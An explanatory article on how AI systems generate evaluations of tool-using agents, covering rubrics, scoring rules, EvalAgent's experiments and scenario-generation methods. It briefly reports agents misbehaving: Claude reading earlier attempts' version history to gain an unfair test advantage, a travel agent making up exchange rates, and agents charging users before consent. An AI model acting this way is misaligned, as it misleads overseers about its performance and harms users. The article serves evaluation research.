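# AI-generated evaluations of LLM agents: metrics, test scenarios and scoring rubrics

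## What is an AI-generated evaluation of an agent?

An AI-generated evaluation of an agent is a test that one AI system writes for another. The test specifies what to measure, which situations to stage, what counts as success and how to score it. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a search function, a database or a payment service, over several steps. It reads a request, then repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next until it stops. The record of a run, called a trace, contains the messages, any visible reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and the timings.

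Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as an input to an AI system plus grading logic applied to the output. According to the guide, an agent evaluation tests the model together with the software that passes it instructions and carries out its tool calls, because both affect the score.

### The parts of an evaluation

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (fixed, published test sets) for language models. It split each benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task that stands in for that phenomenon, a metric that scores the task, and the claim that the benchmark's makers draw from the score. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. To evaluate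 an agent, someone also has to build the environment in which it acts.

An imaginary hotel-booking agent has three tools: search, book and cancel. The book tool charges the traveller's saved card. The agent's instructions contain one firm rule: before booking, it must state the hotel, dates and total price, and get the user's agreement. A small evaluation of this agent could look like this.

| Part | What it is | In the hotel example |
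|---|---|---|
| Quality | The property that the evaluation should measure | Whether the agent spends money only with the user's consent |
| Scenario | One test case: a request, a starting environment, any simulated user, and the expected outcome | A traveller wants two nights in Lisbon, 12 to 14 March, for at most €150 a night. A second model plays the traveller and accepts any offer that fits. Expected: one matching reservation, with the traveller's agreement before the charge |
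| Environment | The world on which the tools act | A practice database of 40 hotels, three of which fit; an empty reservations table; a dummy card |
| Metric | A rule that turns traces or outputs into a number | Confirmation rate: of all runs with a booking, the share in which the user agreed to the price first |
| Rubric or verifier | A list of criteria for judging the work, or a program that checks the outcome directly | The three criteria below; a query to the reservations table |
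| Judge | A model that applies the criteria and returns a verdict | A language model that reads the whole trace |
| Combining rule | The way several results become one score | All three criteria must hold |

The rubric has three lines:

1. The reservation in the database matches the city, the dates and the price limit.
2. The user agreed to the hotel and the total price before the agent called the book tool.
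3. The agent's closing message gives the hotel, dates and price as they stand in the database.

Suppose the agent searches, picks a hotel at €132 a night and calls the book tool. It then tells the traveller that the room costs €264 and asks whether that is all right. The traveller says yes. The judge marks criteria 1 and 3 as met but criterion 2 as not met, because the agent called the book tool before the traveller agreed.

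The combining rule can reverse the result. Anthropic lists weighted scoring, where the combined score has to reach a threshold, binary scoring, where every grader must pass, and hybrids of the two. With equal weights the run above earns two thirds and clears a threshold of 0.6. If every criterion must hold, it fails. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, use a hybrid in AgentPex, their tool for checking traces against the rules in an agent's own instructions:

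$$S = \min\left(\min_{c \in C} S_c,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the score on check $i$, $w_i$ is its weight (3, 2 or 1), and $C$ is the set of critical checks. The total is the weighted average or the lowest critical score, whichever is lower. If consent is a critical check, the hotel run gets zero regardless of its other scores. That seems right for an agent that spends other people's money, but much too harsh for a slip of tone. AgentPex always treats its check of output rules as critical, and those rules cover both style and user confirmation.

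### Judging and generating

A person could have written everything in the table and left only the verdict to a model. This is judging, usually called LLM-as-a-judge, and it is now routine. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), whose system EvalAgent writes evaluations from an agent's code and traces, distinguishes judging from evaluation generation, which is deciding what to assess and how. Judging requires existing criteria. To generate this evaluation, a model would have to infer from the agent's instructions, code or past traces that consent matters more than response time, and then write the rubric, stage the Lisbon request and supply the query to the reservations table.

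Judges and generators also make different errors. A judge may misread a trace when applying a sound rule, but a second reader with the same rubric can catch the mistake. If the generator leaves a rule out of the rubric, even the most careful judge will pass an agent that breaks it.

Many systems both generate evaluation criteria and apply them. AgentPex extracts checkable rules from the agent's standing instructions, then judges each trace by them. Sharma and colleagues used one model, GPT-5 mini, for both steps, though they suspect that extraction needs a stronger model than checking does. The judge in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) generates criteria on a small scale. It has to name the violations worth checking for a task before it looks at any evidence. It then investigates with tools and may pursue hazards it had not named.

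An AI-generated evaluation involves four roles: the person who requests it, the evaluation generator that writes it, the target agent that takes it, and the judge. Many scenarios add a simulated user. The person may specify very little. For a hotel-search agent in their test set, Zhou and colleagues prepared one request that asked only for an evaluation plan based on the code and traces, and another that asked how well the results matched location, dates and amenities. Read literally, the second request gives the generator no reason to test payment.

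A single model can fill every role except the person's, and often fills at least two. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested GPT-5 and two other models, and used GPT-5 to judge all three. In the AgentPex experiments, GPT-4.1 was one of the agents tested and also played the customer for every agent. Such overlap gives the evaluator and the agent a shared stack (any model, specification or tool they have in common) and possibly the same blind spots.

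### Why agents are harder to test than single answers

An agent can usually do its job in several good ways. Three hotels fit the Lisbon request, and the agent may search by price or by district, once or five times. *DynSTEER* (2026), a paper on grading traces, criticises existing evaluators for comparing each run with a single reference path, which penalises legitimate alternatives. Anthropic likewise reports from practice that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls are brittle, and that grading what the agent produced is often better.

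Even a list of acceptable outcomes can be incomplete. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user, but the airline might not favor it. Whether the run succeeded depends on whose interests the evaluation should represent, and reading the trace more closely won't settle that.

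Grading only the outcome misses cases like the hotel run, where the database is right but the agent broke the rule. Cao and colleagues call this corrupt success. They divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and compare these with one another and with the policy. For the hotel agent, reading means searching, writing means booking and cancelling, and communicating means sending messages. Four checks cover whether the agent reported the data it had read, stated the policy correctly, acted within it, and did what it said it had done. Two more cover the user's wishes and questions. Failing any of the six sets the score to zero.

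On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, between 27% and 78% of the successes of three models failed at least one check. The checks also reversed the order of two models on retail tasks. Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61% on outcomes alone, but they scored 16% and 27% once the checks applied. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline cases and confirmed roughly 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the judge raised few false alarms there, but reading flagged cases cannot reveal the violations it missed.

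AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a perfect outcome score on τ²-bench. By far the most common violation across that model's runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbid this, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Skipping a required identity check is more serious, and Sharma and colleagues found seven instances in runs by OpenAI's o4-mini.

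Anthropic's advice and these findings are compatible if the evaluation lets the agent choose its own route and checks only the steps that a rule governs. The hotel agent may search however it likes, but it must get consent before making the charge. To check this, the judge needs access to the agent's steps. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares two judges of a customer-support agent. The outcome judge receives only the goal and the final answer, and is instructed not to report a fault merely because it cannot verify a procedural step. The full-trace judge receives every thought, tool call and result, and counts a right answer reached the wrong way as a failure.

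Agents also change things outside the conversation. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. The evaluation therefore has to supply a database that the agent can alter, inspect it afterwards, and restore it before the next run. Anything left over from earlier runs can affect the results. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history of earlier attempts. Mistakes also compound over a run. A wrong date in a hotel search leads to a wrong booking, a wrong charge and perhaps a cancellation fee.

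### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality that the evaluation claims to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same score. Psychology researchers developed the idea of validity, under the name construct validity, for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to language models and points out that the goal is a sound estimate of a capability, not a reliable benchmark in itself.

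Suppose a generator writes a program that measures consent by searching the hotel agent's messages for the word "confirm". The program is perfectly reliable, since it returns the same number every time on the same traces. But it passes an agent that charges the card and then writes "I can confirm your booking", and fails one that asks "Shall I charge €264 to your card?" and waits for the answer. A judge with the three-line rubric is far more valid but somewhat less reliable, since a language model may decide a borderline case differently on a second reading.

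Something similar happened on τ-bench, which grades mainly by the final state of the database. On some tasks, the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks, and that these scores stay the same when the test is repeated. By comparison, Cao and colleagues measured 40% for Mistral-Large-3 on airline tasks, though perhaps on a different version of the benchmark.

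"Reliability" can also describe the agent rather than the evaluation, which invites confusion. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the word for whether an agent does the same job equally well each time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time (0.75³). An evaluation that reports 75% for this agent every month is reliable even though the agent is not.

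*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It adds external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones. The simulated traveller in the Lisbon scenario accepts any offer that fits, so a high confirmation rate is weak evidence of how the agent would handle travellers who change their dates halfway or answer "maybe". The guidance also warns that automating grading favours qualities that a machine can score easily. Grading by a search for the word "confirm" is a small example of this.

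### Why people want to automate the design

Designing an evaluation by hand is slow because someone has to choose the criteria, add logging to the agent's code and read through traces, then repeat much of this for the next agent. Databricks sells a tool that writes test cases from a customer's documents. Its documentation, *Synthesize evaluation sets*, says the tool is needed because manual work takes time and covering all of an agent's functions is difficult. By contrast, EvalAgent took about four minutes to write an evaluation, and AgentPex took a little over two minutes and about two US cents to check each trace. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* similarly describes automated benchmarks in general as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

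Fixed tests also become less useful over time. A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose from 30% to above 80% within a year. Published questions can also leak into training data, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks in their review reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which raises that risk. A generator can write a thousand new hotel requests on the morning of the test, so no model will have memorised them, but they may not be hard enough and their expected outcomes may be wrong.

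Even some people who build tools for this work distrust full automation. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) criticize evaluation tools for pushing developers towards generic metrics and fully automated tests before anyone has looked at the data. They made this criticism while releasing instructions that teach coding agents to run evaluations, so they object more to the order of the steps than to the use of AI.

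## Can an AI system build a working evaluation from an agent's code?

An AI system can often build a working evaluation from an agent's code, if "working" means that the evaluation runs and returns usable numbers. In the fullest experiment on this, published in May 2026, Zhou and colleagues at Amazon Web Services used EvalAgent to write evaluations for 20 agents. About two thirds of the evaluations worked on the first run. There is much less evidence that scores from such evaluations separate good agents from bad ones.

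### How EvalAgent works

EvalAgent runs on top of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can read files, edit code and run commands. It works in six stages:

1. **Plan.** EvalAgent reads the target agent's code and traces. It then writes a plan that describes the agent, defines a few metrics with scoring rubrics and outlines test scenarios.
2. **Test cases.** It writes each case as a request, a category and an expected behaviour. One example asks for the latest developments in AI and expects the agent to search the web and give a factual answer. Users can substitute cases from another source.
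3. **Instrumentation.** It adds a few lines to the agent's code so that every model call and tool call leaves a record.
4. **Trace collection.** It runs the agent on the cases and trims the records to operation names, inputs, outputs, tool details and timings.
5. **Evaluation code.** It turns the plan into a Python program that loads the traces, applies each metric and adds up the results. Some metrics are fixed checks, and others send a question to a judge.
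6. **Report.** It summarises the scores, suggests causes for the failures and recommends fixes in order of priority.

Zhou and colleagues argue that coding assistants can already read code and write tests, but don't know what is worth measuring in an agent. They supply this knowledge as "evaluation skills", packages of material that the assistant loads when a stage calls for them. There are three kinds:

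- **Procedural instructions** set out the steps and limits of a stage. The planning instructions ask for two to four metrics, each covering a different aspect of behaviour. The coding instructions ask for 200 to 400 lines in two to four files, with nothing beyond the plan.
- **Reusable code and templates** include outlines for the plan and the report, code for reading traces, and sample metrics for DeepEval, an open-source evaluation library.
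- **Dynamic resources** fetch current software documentation through a service called Context7. Libraries keep changing after a model's training ends, so its memory of how to call them may be out of date.

### The experiment

The benchmark, AgentEvalBench, contains 20 existing agents from 14 fields. They include a Hilton hotel search, a medical document processor and an operator of network switches. Most are small. The average agent has 957 lines of code and about three tools, and half have fewer than 400 lines.

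Each agent comes with five test scenarios and two requests to the evaluator, which makes 40 cases. As with the hotel search described earlier, only the specific request, not the generic one, includes a goal. For the medical agent, the goal is to check whether the agent extracts the right medical entities and diagnoses.

The researchers collected all the traces in advance and gave the same ones to every method that used traces, so the experiment tests only planning and code writing. It does not test whether EvalAgent can write good scenarios, instrument an unfamiliar agent or produce a useful report.

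Zhou and colleagues compared EvalAgent with four simpler methods, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying generators. They measured Eval@1, the share of cases in which the generated code runs without errors and gives meaningful results on the first attempt.

| Method | How it works | Eval@1 with Haiku 4.5 | Eval@1 with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | The model gets the code, traces and request in one prompt and has no tools | 15% (6 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
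| Code only | A coding assistant works from the agent's code, without traces | 45% (18) | 60% (24) |
| Direct coding | A coding assistant with code and traces writes the evaluation straight away | 17.5% (7) | 35% (14) |
| Plan first | The same assistant writes a plan, then the evaluation | 32.5% (13) | 30% (12) |
| EvalAgent | Plan first, with evaluation skills | 62.5% (25) | 65% (26) |

A program can run perfectly and still measure nothing. Eval@1 therefore counts three kinds of vacuous success as failures:

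1. The output is uninformative, for example because every score is zero or every agent gets the same score.
2. The program uses invented, mocked or hard-coded data instead of the agent's real output.
3. The program treats the agent's own predictions as the correct answers, so the score is the same whatever the agent does.

### What the headline compares

Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract that EvalAgent raises Eval@1 from 17.5% to 65%. The 17.5% is the score for the single prompt, where the model cannot open files or run code. Few developers with a coding assistant would work that way. The code-only assistant, which also had no evaluation skills, reached 60% with Sonnet. That is two fewer cases out of 40 than EvalAgent, a gap that could easily be chance.

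The researchers offer two explanations for the 60%. One is that without traces, the assistant avoids the difficult job of parsing them. The other is that some code-only evaluations ran on unit-test stubs (stand-ins for the real agent) instead of real behaviour, which inflated the figure. But the researchers define an evaluation on mocked data as a failure, so those cases should not have counted towards the 60%.

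Whoever scored the cases seems not to have applied the rule strictly. Strict scoring would lower the code-only figure, perhaps by a lot, and widen EvalAgent's lead. It might also lower the other figures, including EvalAgent's, if they include vacuous results. The reported Eval@1 figures don't establish which of the two methods is better.

The comparison with plan first is fairer, because both methods used the same model, the same traces and the same two steps. With Sonnet, EvalAgent succeeded in 26 cases and plan first in 12. With Haiku, EvalAgent succeeded in 25 and plan first in 13. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, so the skills helped.

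### Which parts of the system helped

Part of the benefit may come from asking for fewer metrics. In a separate test with Sonnet, Zhou and colleagues told each method exactly how many metrics to write.

| Method | 1 metric | 3 metrics | 5 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct coding | 55% | 50% | 30% |
| Plan first | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| EvalAgent | 60% | 55% | 65% |

All nine figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each is based on 20 cases and that one case moves a figure by five points. With one or three metrics, the skills made almost no difference. A plain instruction to write one metric raised direct coding from 35% in the main experiment to 55%.

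With five metrics, EvalAgent did much better than direct coding. Zhou and colleagues explain that direct coding writes new trace-reading code for each metric, which adds more chances to fail, while EvalAgent reuses one pattern. This explanation is only partly right, because many failures probably affect a whole evaluation at once. If each metric failed independently, direct coding's success rate would have dropped from 55% with one metric to about 5% with five (0.55⁵), but it dropped only to 30%.

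Current documentation mattered even more. Without Context7, which supplies it, EvalAgent's Eval@1 fell from 62.5% to 47.5% with Haiku and from 65% to 20% with Sonnet. Sonnet's 20% was lower than its scores with plan first (30%) and direct coding (35%), neither of which used skills. The common error was omitting the prefix "bedrock/", which specifies the cloud service to call, from the judge model's name. The remaining skills steer the generator towards an evaluation library whose conventions it may not know.

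Lack of documentation also led to poor metrics. For the Hilton agent, the evaluation code fell back on matching place names. It could award points only for requests about San Francisco's financial district and gave all others zero.

Even with documentation, 14 of Sonnet's 40 evaluations failed, nine of them because Sonnet left out a function that DeepEval's default mode for running metrics needs. Zhou and colleagues estimate that changing one setting would raise Sonnet's Eval@1 to 87.5%. Haiku's 15 failures had more varied causes, including code that treated timestamps as text. Most of the agents with a failed evaluation had a failure under only one of the two requests, so a second attempt might well succeed.

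This is fairly good news for developers, since a crash is obvious and usually easy to fix. Evaluations that run but report nonsense are more dangerous. The plan-first approach often produced these. Its code caught errors and kept running, but misread the trace format and returned zero for every metric. Planning still raised Eval@1 from 17.5% to 32.5% with Haiku, but lowered it slightly with Sonnet, from 35% to 30%.

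The evidence on whether traces help is mixed. Giving the assistant traces cut Eval@1 from 45% to 17.5% with Haiku and from 60% to 35% with Sonnet. But when a second model compared the evaluations in pairs, it chose the trace-based ones 73% of the time with Haiku and 77% with Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues call this a "73–77% quality improvement" in their conclusion, but it is a win rate, where 50% would mean no difference.

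Their own count of what the evaluations contained is less favourable. Under the generic request with Sonnet, 14 of the 20 code-only evaluations used a judge, but only 9 of the 20 did when the assistant also had traces. With traces, the assistant measured durations and counted calls instead. Without guidance, a generator may use traces only for what is easy to count.

### How the generated evaluations go wrong

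Zhou and colleagues describe three recurring faults in evaluations that a coding assistant writes without skills. They illustrate these faults with the 20 evaluations that each method produced with Sonnet in response to the generic request.

Plan first produced an average of 12 metrics per agent, direct coding about seven, and EvalAgent 1.4. Many of the extra metrics, such as response-time percentiles and token counts, are weak evidence of whether the agent did its job.

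Plan first wrote much more code than EvalAgent, averaging 1,902 lines per agent against 289. For an agent that answers questions about cities, it wrote 2,290 lines in 22 files, including modules that the program never used, while EvalAgent wrote 207 lines in two files. Eleven of the 20 plan-first evaluations contained a report generator that was never called. Anyone checking such an evaluation has to read all of this code or work out which parts to skip.

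In **plan-code drift**, the plan calls for judging meaning, but the code counts words. For a career adviser, the 1,031-line plan specified review by a subject expert on a scale of 1 to 5, but the code called a function named `check_keyword_presence`. For a trip planner, the code scored itineraries by searching for 30 action verbs, so "The museum was closed" earned the same score as a detailed plan for a visit. This is the most serious of the three faults because anyone who reads only the plan will approve the evaluation.

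Each simpler method used keyword matching in seven to 15 of its 20 evaluations, while EvalAgent used it in four. The difference is smaller than these counts suggest, because many of the simpler methods' evaluations that matched keywords also used a judge. Of the 20 plan-first evaluations, 14 included a judge and five relied on keywords alone.

EvalAgent's metric for the trip planner is better, but it doesn't compare the itinerary with the results of the agent's searches. A judge checks whether the itinerary covers research on the destination, local tips, restaurants and a timed plan for each day. The judge receives only the traveller's request and the final answer, so an itinerary full of invented restaurants could get full marks.

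HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Evaluate AI agents systematically with Agent-EvalKit* reprints AWS's account of Agent-EvalKit, an open-source toolkit based on EvalAgent. AWS used it to test its own travel agent after developers noticed suspiciously precise numbers in the agent's answers. The toolkit planned three metrics, generated 100 multi-turn test sessions and ran them. The agent scored 83.9% for response quality and 64.5% for giving its tools correct inputs, but only 32.3% for faithfulness, which is whether its answers rest on what the tools returned. When a web search returned nothing, the agent made up exchange rates and temperatures.

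This case goes beyond the benchmark experiment because it covers all six stages, and it suggests that the process can expose a serious fault. But it involves only one agent, which the vendor chose, and the developers already suspected the problem. AWS advises users to review generated test cases before running them and to compare the judge's scores periodically with those of human experts.

### Who decides which evaluation is better?

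There is no answer key for judging an evaluation, so Zhou and colleagues compared evaluations in pairs. Their meta-evaluator, Claude Opus 4.5 with tools for opening files, reads the plans and code of both evaluations and picks a winner, or declares a tie, on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | What wins |
|---|---|---|
| Metric relevance | 30% | More metrics that matter for the goal, fewer trivial or redundant ones |
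| Code quality and complexity | 25% | Correct logic first, then fewer files and shorter code |
| Fulfilment of the user's request | 15% | Direct, focused coverage of what the user asked for |
| Plan quality | 15% | Completeness first, then brevity and readability |
| Plan-code alignment | 15% | Code that implements what the plan describes |

The score of evaluation A is

$$\text{Points}_A = \sum_{d} w_d \left(\mathbf{1}[A \text{ wins } d] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{tie on } d]\right)$$

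where $w_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$ and each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The evaluation with more points wins. Metric relevance and code quality together carry 55% of the weight. An evaluation that wins both therefore wins overall, even if it loses on the user's request, the plan and the match between plan and code. If one side has no plan, the weights become 40% for metric relevance, 35% for code quality and 25% for the request.

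By this measure, with Sonnet as the generator, EvalAgent beat plan-first in 36 of 40 cases. It beat code-only in 37 and tied in one, a much clearer lead than the two-case difference in Eval@1.

Most of EvalAgent's lead over plan first came from the two most heavily weighted dimensions, metric relevance, where it won 34 cases and lost four, and code quality, where it won 36 and lost two. On addressing the user's request, it won 15, tied 21 and lost four. Many of those ties occurred because the rubric declares a tie when the request is generic. On plan-code alignment, it won 17, tied 15 and lost eight, a modest result for a system meant to prevent drift between plan and code.

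EvalAgent's advantage was also smaller when the user said what to measure. Across both generators, its win rate against plan first was 97% with the generic request and 80% with the specific one.

The bigger problem is that the rubrics reward EvalAgent for doing what its skills instruct. EvalAgent is instructed to write a few metrics in a few hundred lines. The meta-evaluator is instructed to treat conciseness as a virtue, regard 20 or more metrics as a warning sign, and prefer the shorter of two equally complete plans. This preference is sensible because people can check and maintain short code more easily, but the comparison cannot show whether an evaluation with one metric misses faults that an evaluation with 12 would catch.

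All the generators and meta-evaluators were Claude models. A general preference for Claude's work would not favour EvalAgent in these comparisons, because Claude wrote both sides of every pair. However, it is unclear whether the results hold for other models, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Sonnet 4.5, used in place of Opus as meta-evaluator, agreed with it on 86.6% of judgements, but models from one family may well make the same mistakes.

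The researchers also asked three engineers who had at least three years' experience in machine learning and had not worked on EvalAgent to compare it with plan first. Each engineer judged all 40 cases without knowing which system was which, spending an average of 68 minutes per case. They preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of judgements and plan first in 10%, and called the rest ties. The percentages must count judgements on single dimensions, since 79.5% of 40 cases is not a whole number, while 79.5% of 200 (40 cases times five dimensions) is 159.

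The meta-evaluator picked the same overall winner as the majority of experts in 39 of the 40 cases. On individual dimensions, it matched them in 150 of 200 judgements, or 75%. A program that always answered "EvalAgent" would have matched them about 79.5% of the time, because EvalAgent won so often.

The meta-evaluator still did better than a baseline that always predicts the most common outcome. It scored 0.55 on macro-F1, a measure that gives wins, losses and ties equal weight however rare they are, while the baseline would score about 0.30.

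On plan quality, the meta-evaluator matched the experts in only half the cases, although the experts agreed closely with one another (Fleiss' κ of 0.885, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the subjectivity of the question, but given their close agreement, the experts seem to have consistently seen something in the plans that the model missed.

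The human comparison is good evidence that the preference for EvalAgent is not peculiar to Claude. It does little to answer the worry about concision, because the experts used the same five dimensions and rubrics, after two hours of training in how to apply them. Their close agreement suggests that the rubrics are clear, but it doesn't show that the winning evaluation finds more faults in the agent. Testing that would require planting faults in the 20 agents and counting how many each evaluation detects.

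### Do the scores track real quality?

Three other experiments from 2026 come closer to this question, though none of them tests EvalAgent.

*Litmus* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared generated metrics with labels of output quality. Its system, from the accounting firm PwC, also starts from source code. It then has the developer settle questions the code leaves open, such as whether an answer of "insufficient evidence" should count as a success or a failure. A critic model also checks each proposed metric. In one application it rejected 11 of 77, including retrieval metrics for a PDF reader that does no retrieval when it answers a query.

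The metrics were tested on three applications by ranking outputs by score and comparing the order with the labels. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlations were 0.51 for grouping accounts in an audit, 0.72 for answering scientific questions and 0.32 for assessing audit risk. Only the scientific questions had independent labels, and there were just 58 of them. For the two audit tasks, a language model from the same family as the judge supplied the labels.

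The result for scientific questions held up when Gupta and colleagues switched to two OpenAI judges, rising to 0.86 with each. However, they could check only one to four of each application's 12 to 14 metrics against labels, so the validity of most of the generated metrics remains unknown. They also did not show that the developer's answers improve the metrics.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, gave a harder job to five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Each had to build a cheap benchmark that would rank models in the same order as an expensive one. The two expensive benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Given up to 16 hours and the scores and traces of seven models, each builder wrote about 50 tasks and a scoring program. The researchers then ran the new benchmark on those seven models and three that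 the builder had not seen.

The ten generated benchmarks ordered between 41% and 69% of model pairs correctly, and only five did better than guessing, which would get about 50%. The best, by Claude Opus 4.7, ordered 31 of 45 pairs correctly on Terminal-Bench. One by DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered 70% of pairs correctly when both models were available during construction but 14% when the pair included a new model, so it had overfitted to the models available during construction.

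All ten benchmarks ran and returned scores, but as a group they were hardly better than chance at ranking models. An evaluation of a single agent may not be as poor, because the builders had to predict performance on long agent tasks from answers to single prompts, which is harder than checking whether one agent follows its rules.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in ordinary software rather than in agents. It gave coding agents a detailed specification of a program and asked them to write a full set of tests. It then ran the tests on the correct program and on an average of 74 faulty versions, each of which broke one requirement. Of the tests by Claude Opus 5, 96% passed on the correct program, as they should, but together they caught only 55.5% of the faults. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 94% and 50%.

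The models understood the specifications well enough to write programs that passed about 92% of the reference tests, but they had trouble choosing test inputs that would expose a fault. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the faulty version ignored the second path. GPT-5.6 Sol's test used only one path and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5's test used two and caught it.

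Larger test sets also generally caught more faults, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference sets contained. An agent evaluation with one or two metrics and five scenarios could miss faults for the same reason, even if its code is clean.

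## How are test scenarios generated, and how is the right outcome known?

A generator can start from the agent's instructions, a sequence of tool calls, a short description of the desired test, a guess about the agent's weaknesses, or existing data. Some methods find the right outcome by running the correct tool calls on a practice database. In other methods, a model generates the expected outcome, and programs, other models or people have to catch its mistakes.

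Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, set three demands on a set of scenarios for agents that use tools:

1. Every task is solvable and correctly labelled. A program can check for success, and an agent that does what the user wants can reach the expected outcome.
2. The set separates strong agents from weak ones, so the tasks can't all be easy or all be hopeless.
3. The set covers the different ways of combining the agent's tools instead of testing the same few combinations again and again.

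They call the first requirement validity, but it is narrower than the validity of a score, because a hotel task can have a correct label and still not test anything about consent.

It is hard to make test scenarios difficult, checkable, varied and realistic all at once. A vaguer request makes a task harder, but the task may no longer have one right outcome. Having a model solve each task first shows that the task is solvable, but excludes tasks that are too hard for that model. Combining tools at random produces a wide range of scenarios, but most make no sense. When Keren and colleagues drew airline tools at random, a language model rated only 6.7% of the sequences plausible.

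### From the agent's instructions to the expected tool calls

The most obvious route begins with what the agent is for. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an agent's instructions and tool descriptions and had it build each scenario in five steps:

1. List things that users might want from the agent.
2. Write requests for each one, some complete and some with a detail missing, so that the agent has to ask.
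3. Invent the responses that the tools will return.
4. Write the expected tool calls, with their arguments and order.
5. Write criteria for the agent's final answer.

In one scenario, a customer wants to see all orders from the past 30 days and know which have not arrived. The agent should look up the customer and today's date, then list the orders in that period. The tool returns five orders, three of them undelivered.

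The generator can make this scenario harder by changing only the tool's response. In one variant, the tool returns three orders with a summary that gives the total as five, and the agent should report the mismatch rather than invent two more orders. Other variants return errors, several possible matches, far too much text, or hidden instructions. Such variants make up 182 of the 580 scenarios.

Claude writes the expected calls, so it can get them wrong. In one scenario, a customer wanted the refund status of every returned order, and Claude's expected calls used four specific order numbers. The agent could not have known those numbers because it had no tool for finding out which orders had been returned. Naik and colleagues rejected this scenario.

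Scripts checked the structure of each scenario and Claude checked its meaning, and the system rewrote whatever failed. Three agents then attempted the scenario. At least two people independently read the results, and the researchers kept only scenarios that both approved. They used the reasons for rejection to improve the generator's prompts over three rounds. They do not report a rejection rate, so it is unclear how often Claude's expected outcome was wrong.

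Naik and colleagues reduced the test's coverage by dropping scenarios with several equally good solutions, which had led to inconsistent scores. For example, they might have dropped a hotel search that an agent could run by price or by district. The simulated tools narrow the test further because each one is a table that matches expected arguments to prepared responses. An agent that runs a sensible search Claude did not foresee may get an empty result.

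Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, got both the tool calls and the final answer right in 74.8% of scenarios. Averaged over three platforms, its score fell from 82.3% on one-step scenarios to 51.2% on seven-step ones. For GPT-5.2 Pro, more than half of the failures were missing tool calls, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. Some of these omissions may be harmless, but the judge fails any run that lacks an expected call.

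The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 sampled cases. The same model also wrote and checked the scenarios, which may favor other Claude models. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, whose platform was one of the three they tested, but the choice of platform changed each model's score by less than four points.

### From tool calls back to a request

TASTE, a method from Keren and colleagues, chooses sequences of tools first and then generates a story for each. They argue that test writers who begin with a story end up testing whichever tools the story happens to need. The 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, for example, require only 30 different sequences of tools.

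To find sensible sequences, it learns which tools tend to follow one another. A language model labels each sampled sequence as plausible or implausible, and the sampler updates its counts. The probability of choosing tool $t$ after the two preceding tools $c$ is

$$P(t \mid c) \propto \left(\frac{S^{+}(t \mid c)}{S^{-}(t \mid c)}\right)^{T}$$

where $S^{+}$ is how often $t$ followed $c$ in plausible sequences, $S^{-}$ is how often it did so in implausible ones, and both are smoothed so that neither is zero. The exponent $T$ falls from 3 towards 1 during training, which makes the choices more varied. The sampler soon learns, for instance, not to change a reservation straight after cancelling it. After 3,000 attempts, the language model accepted 86.7% of its airline sequences. The method then draws 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones and takes a typical member of each group.

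For the hotel-booking agent, the rest of the process could go like this:

1. **Sequence.** The sampler proposes search, cancel, book. This is plausible, since a traveller might want to switch hotels.
2. **Request.** The generator writes: "Find me a cheaper hotel in Lisbon for the same dates and cancel my old booking."
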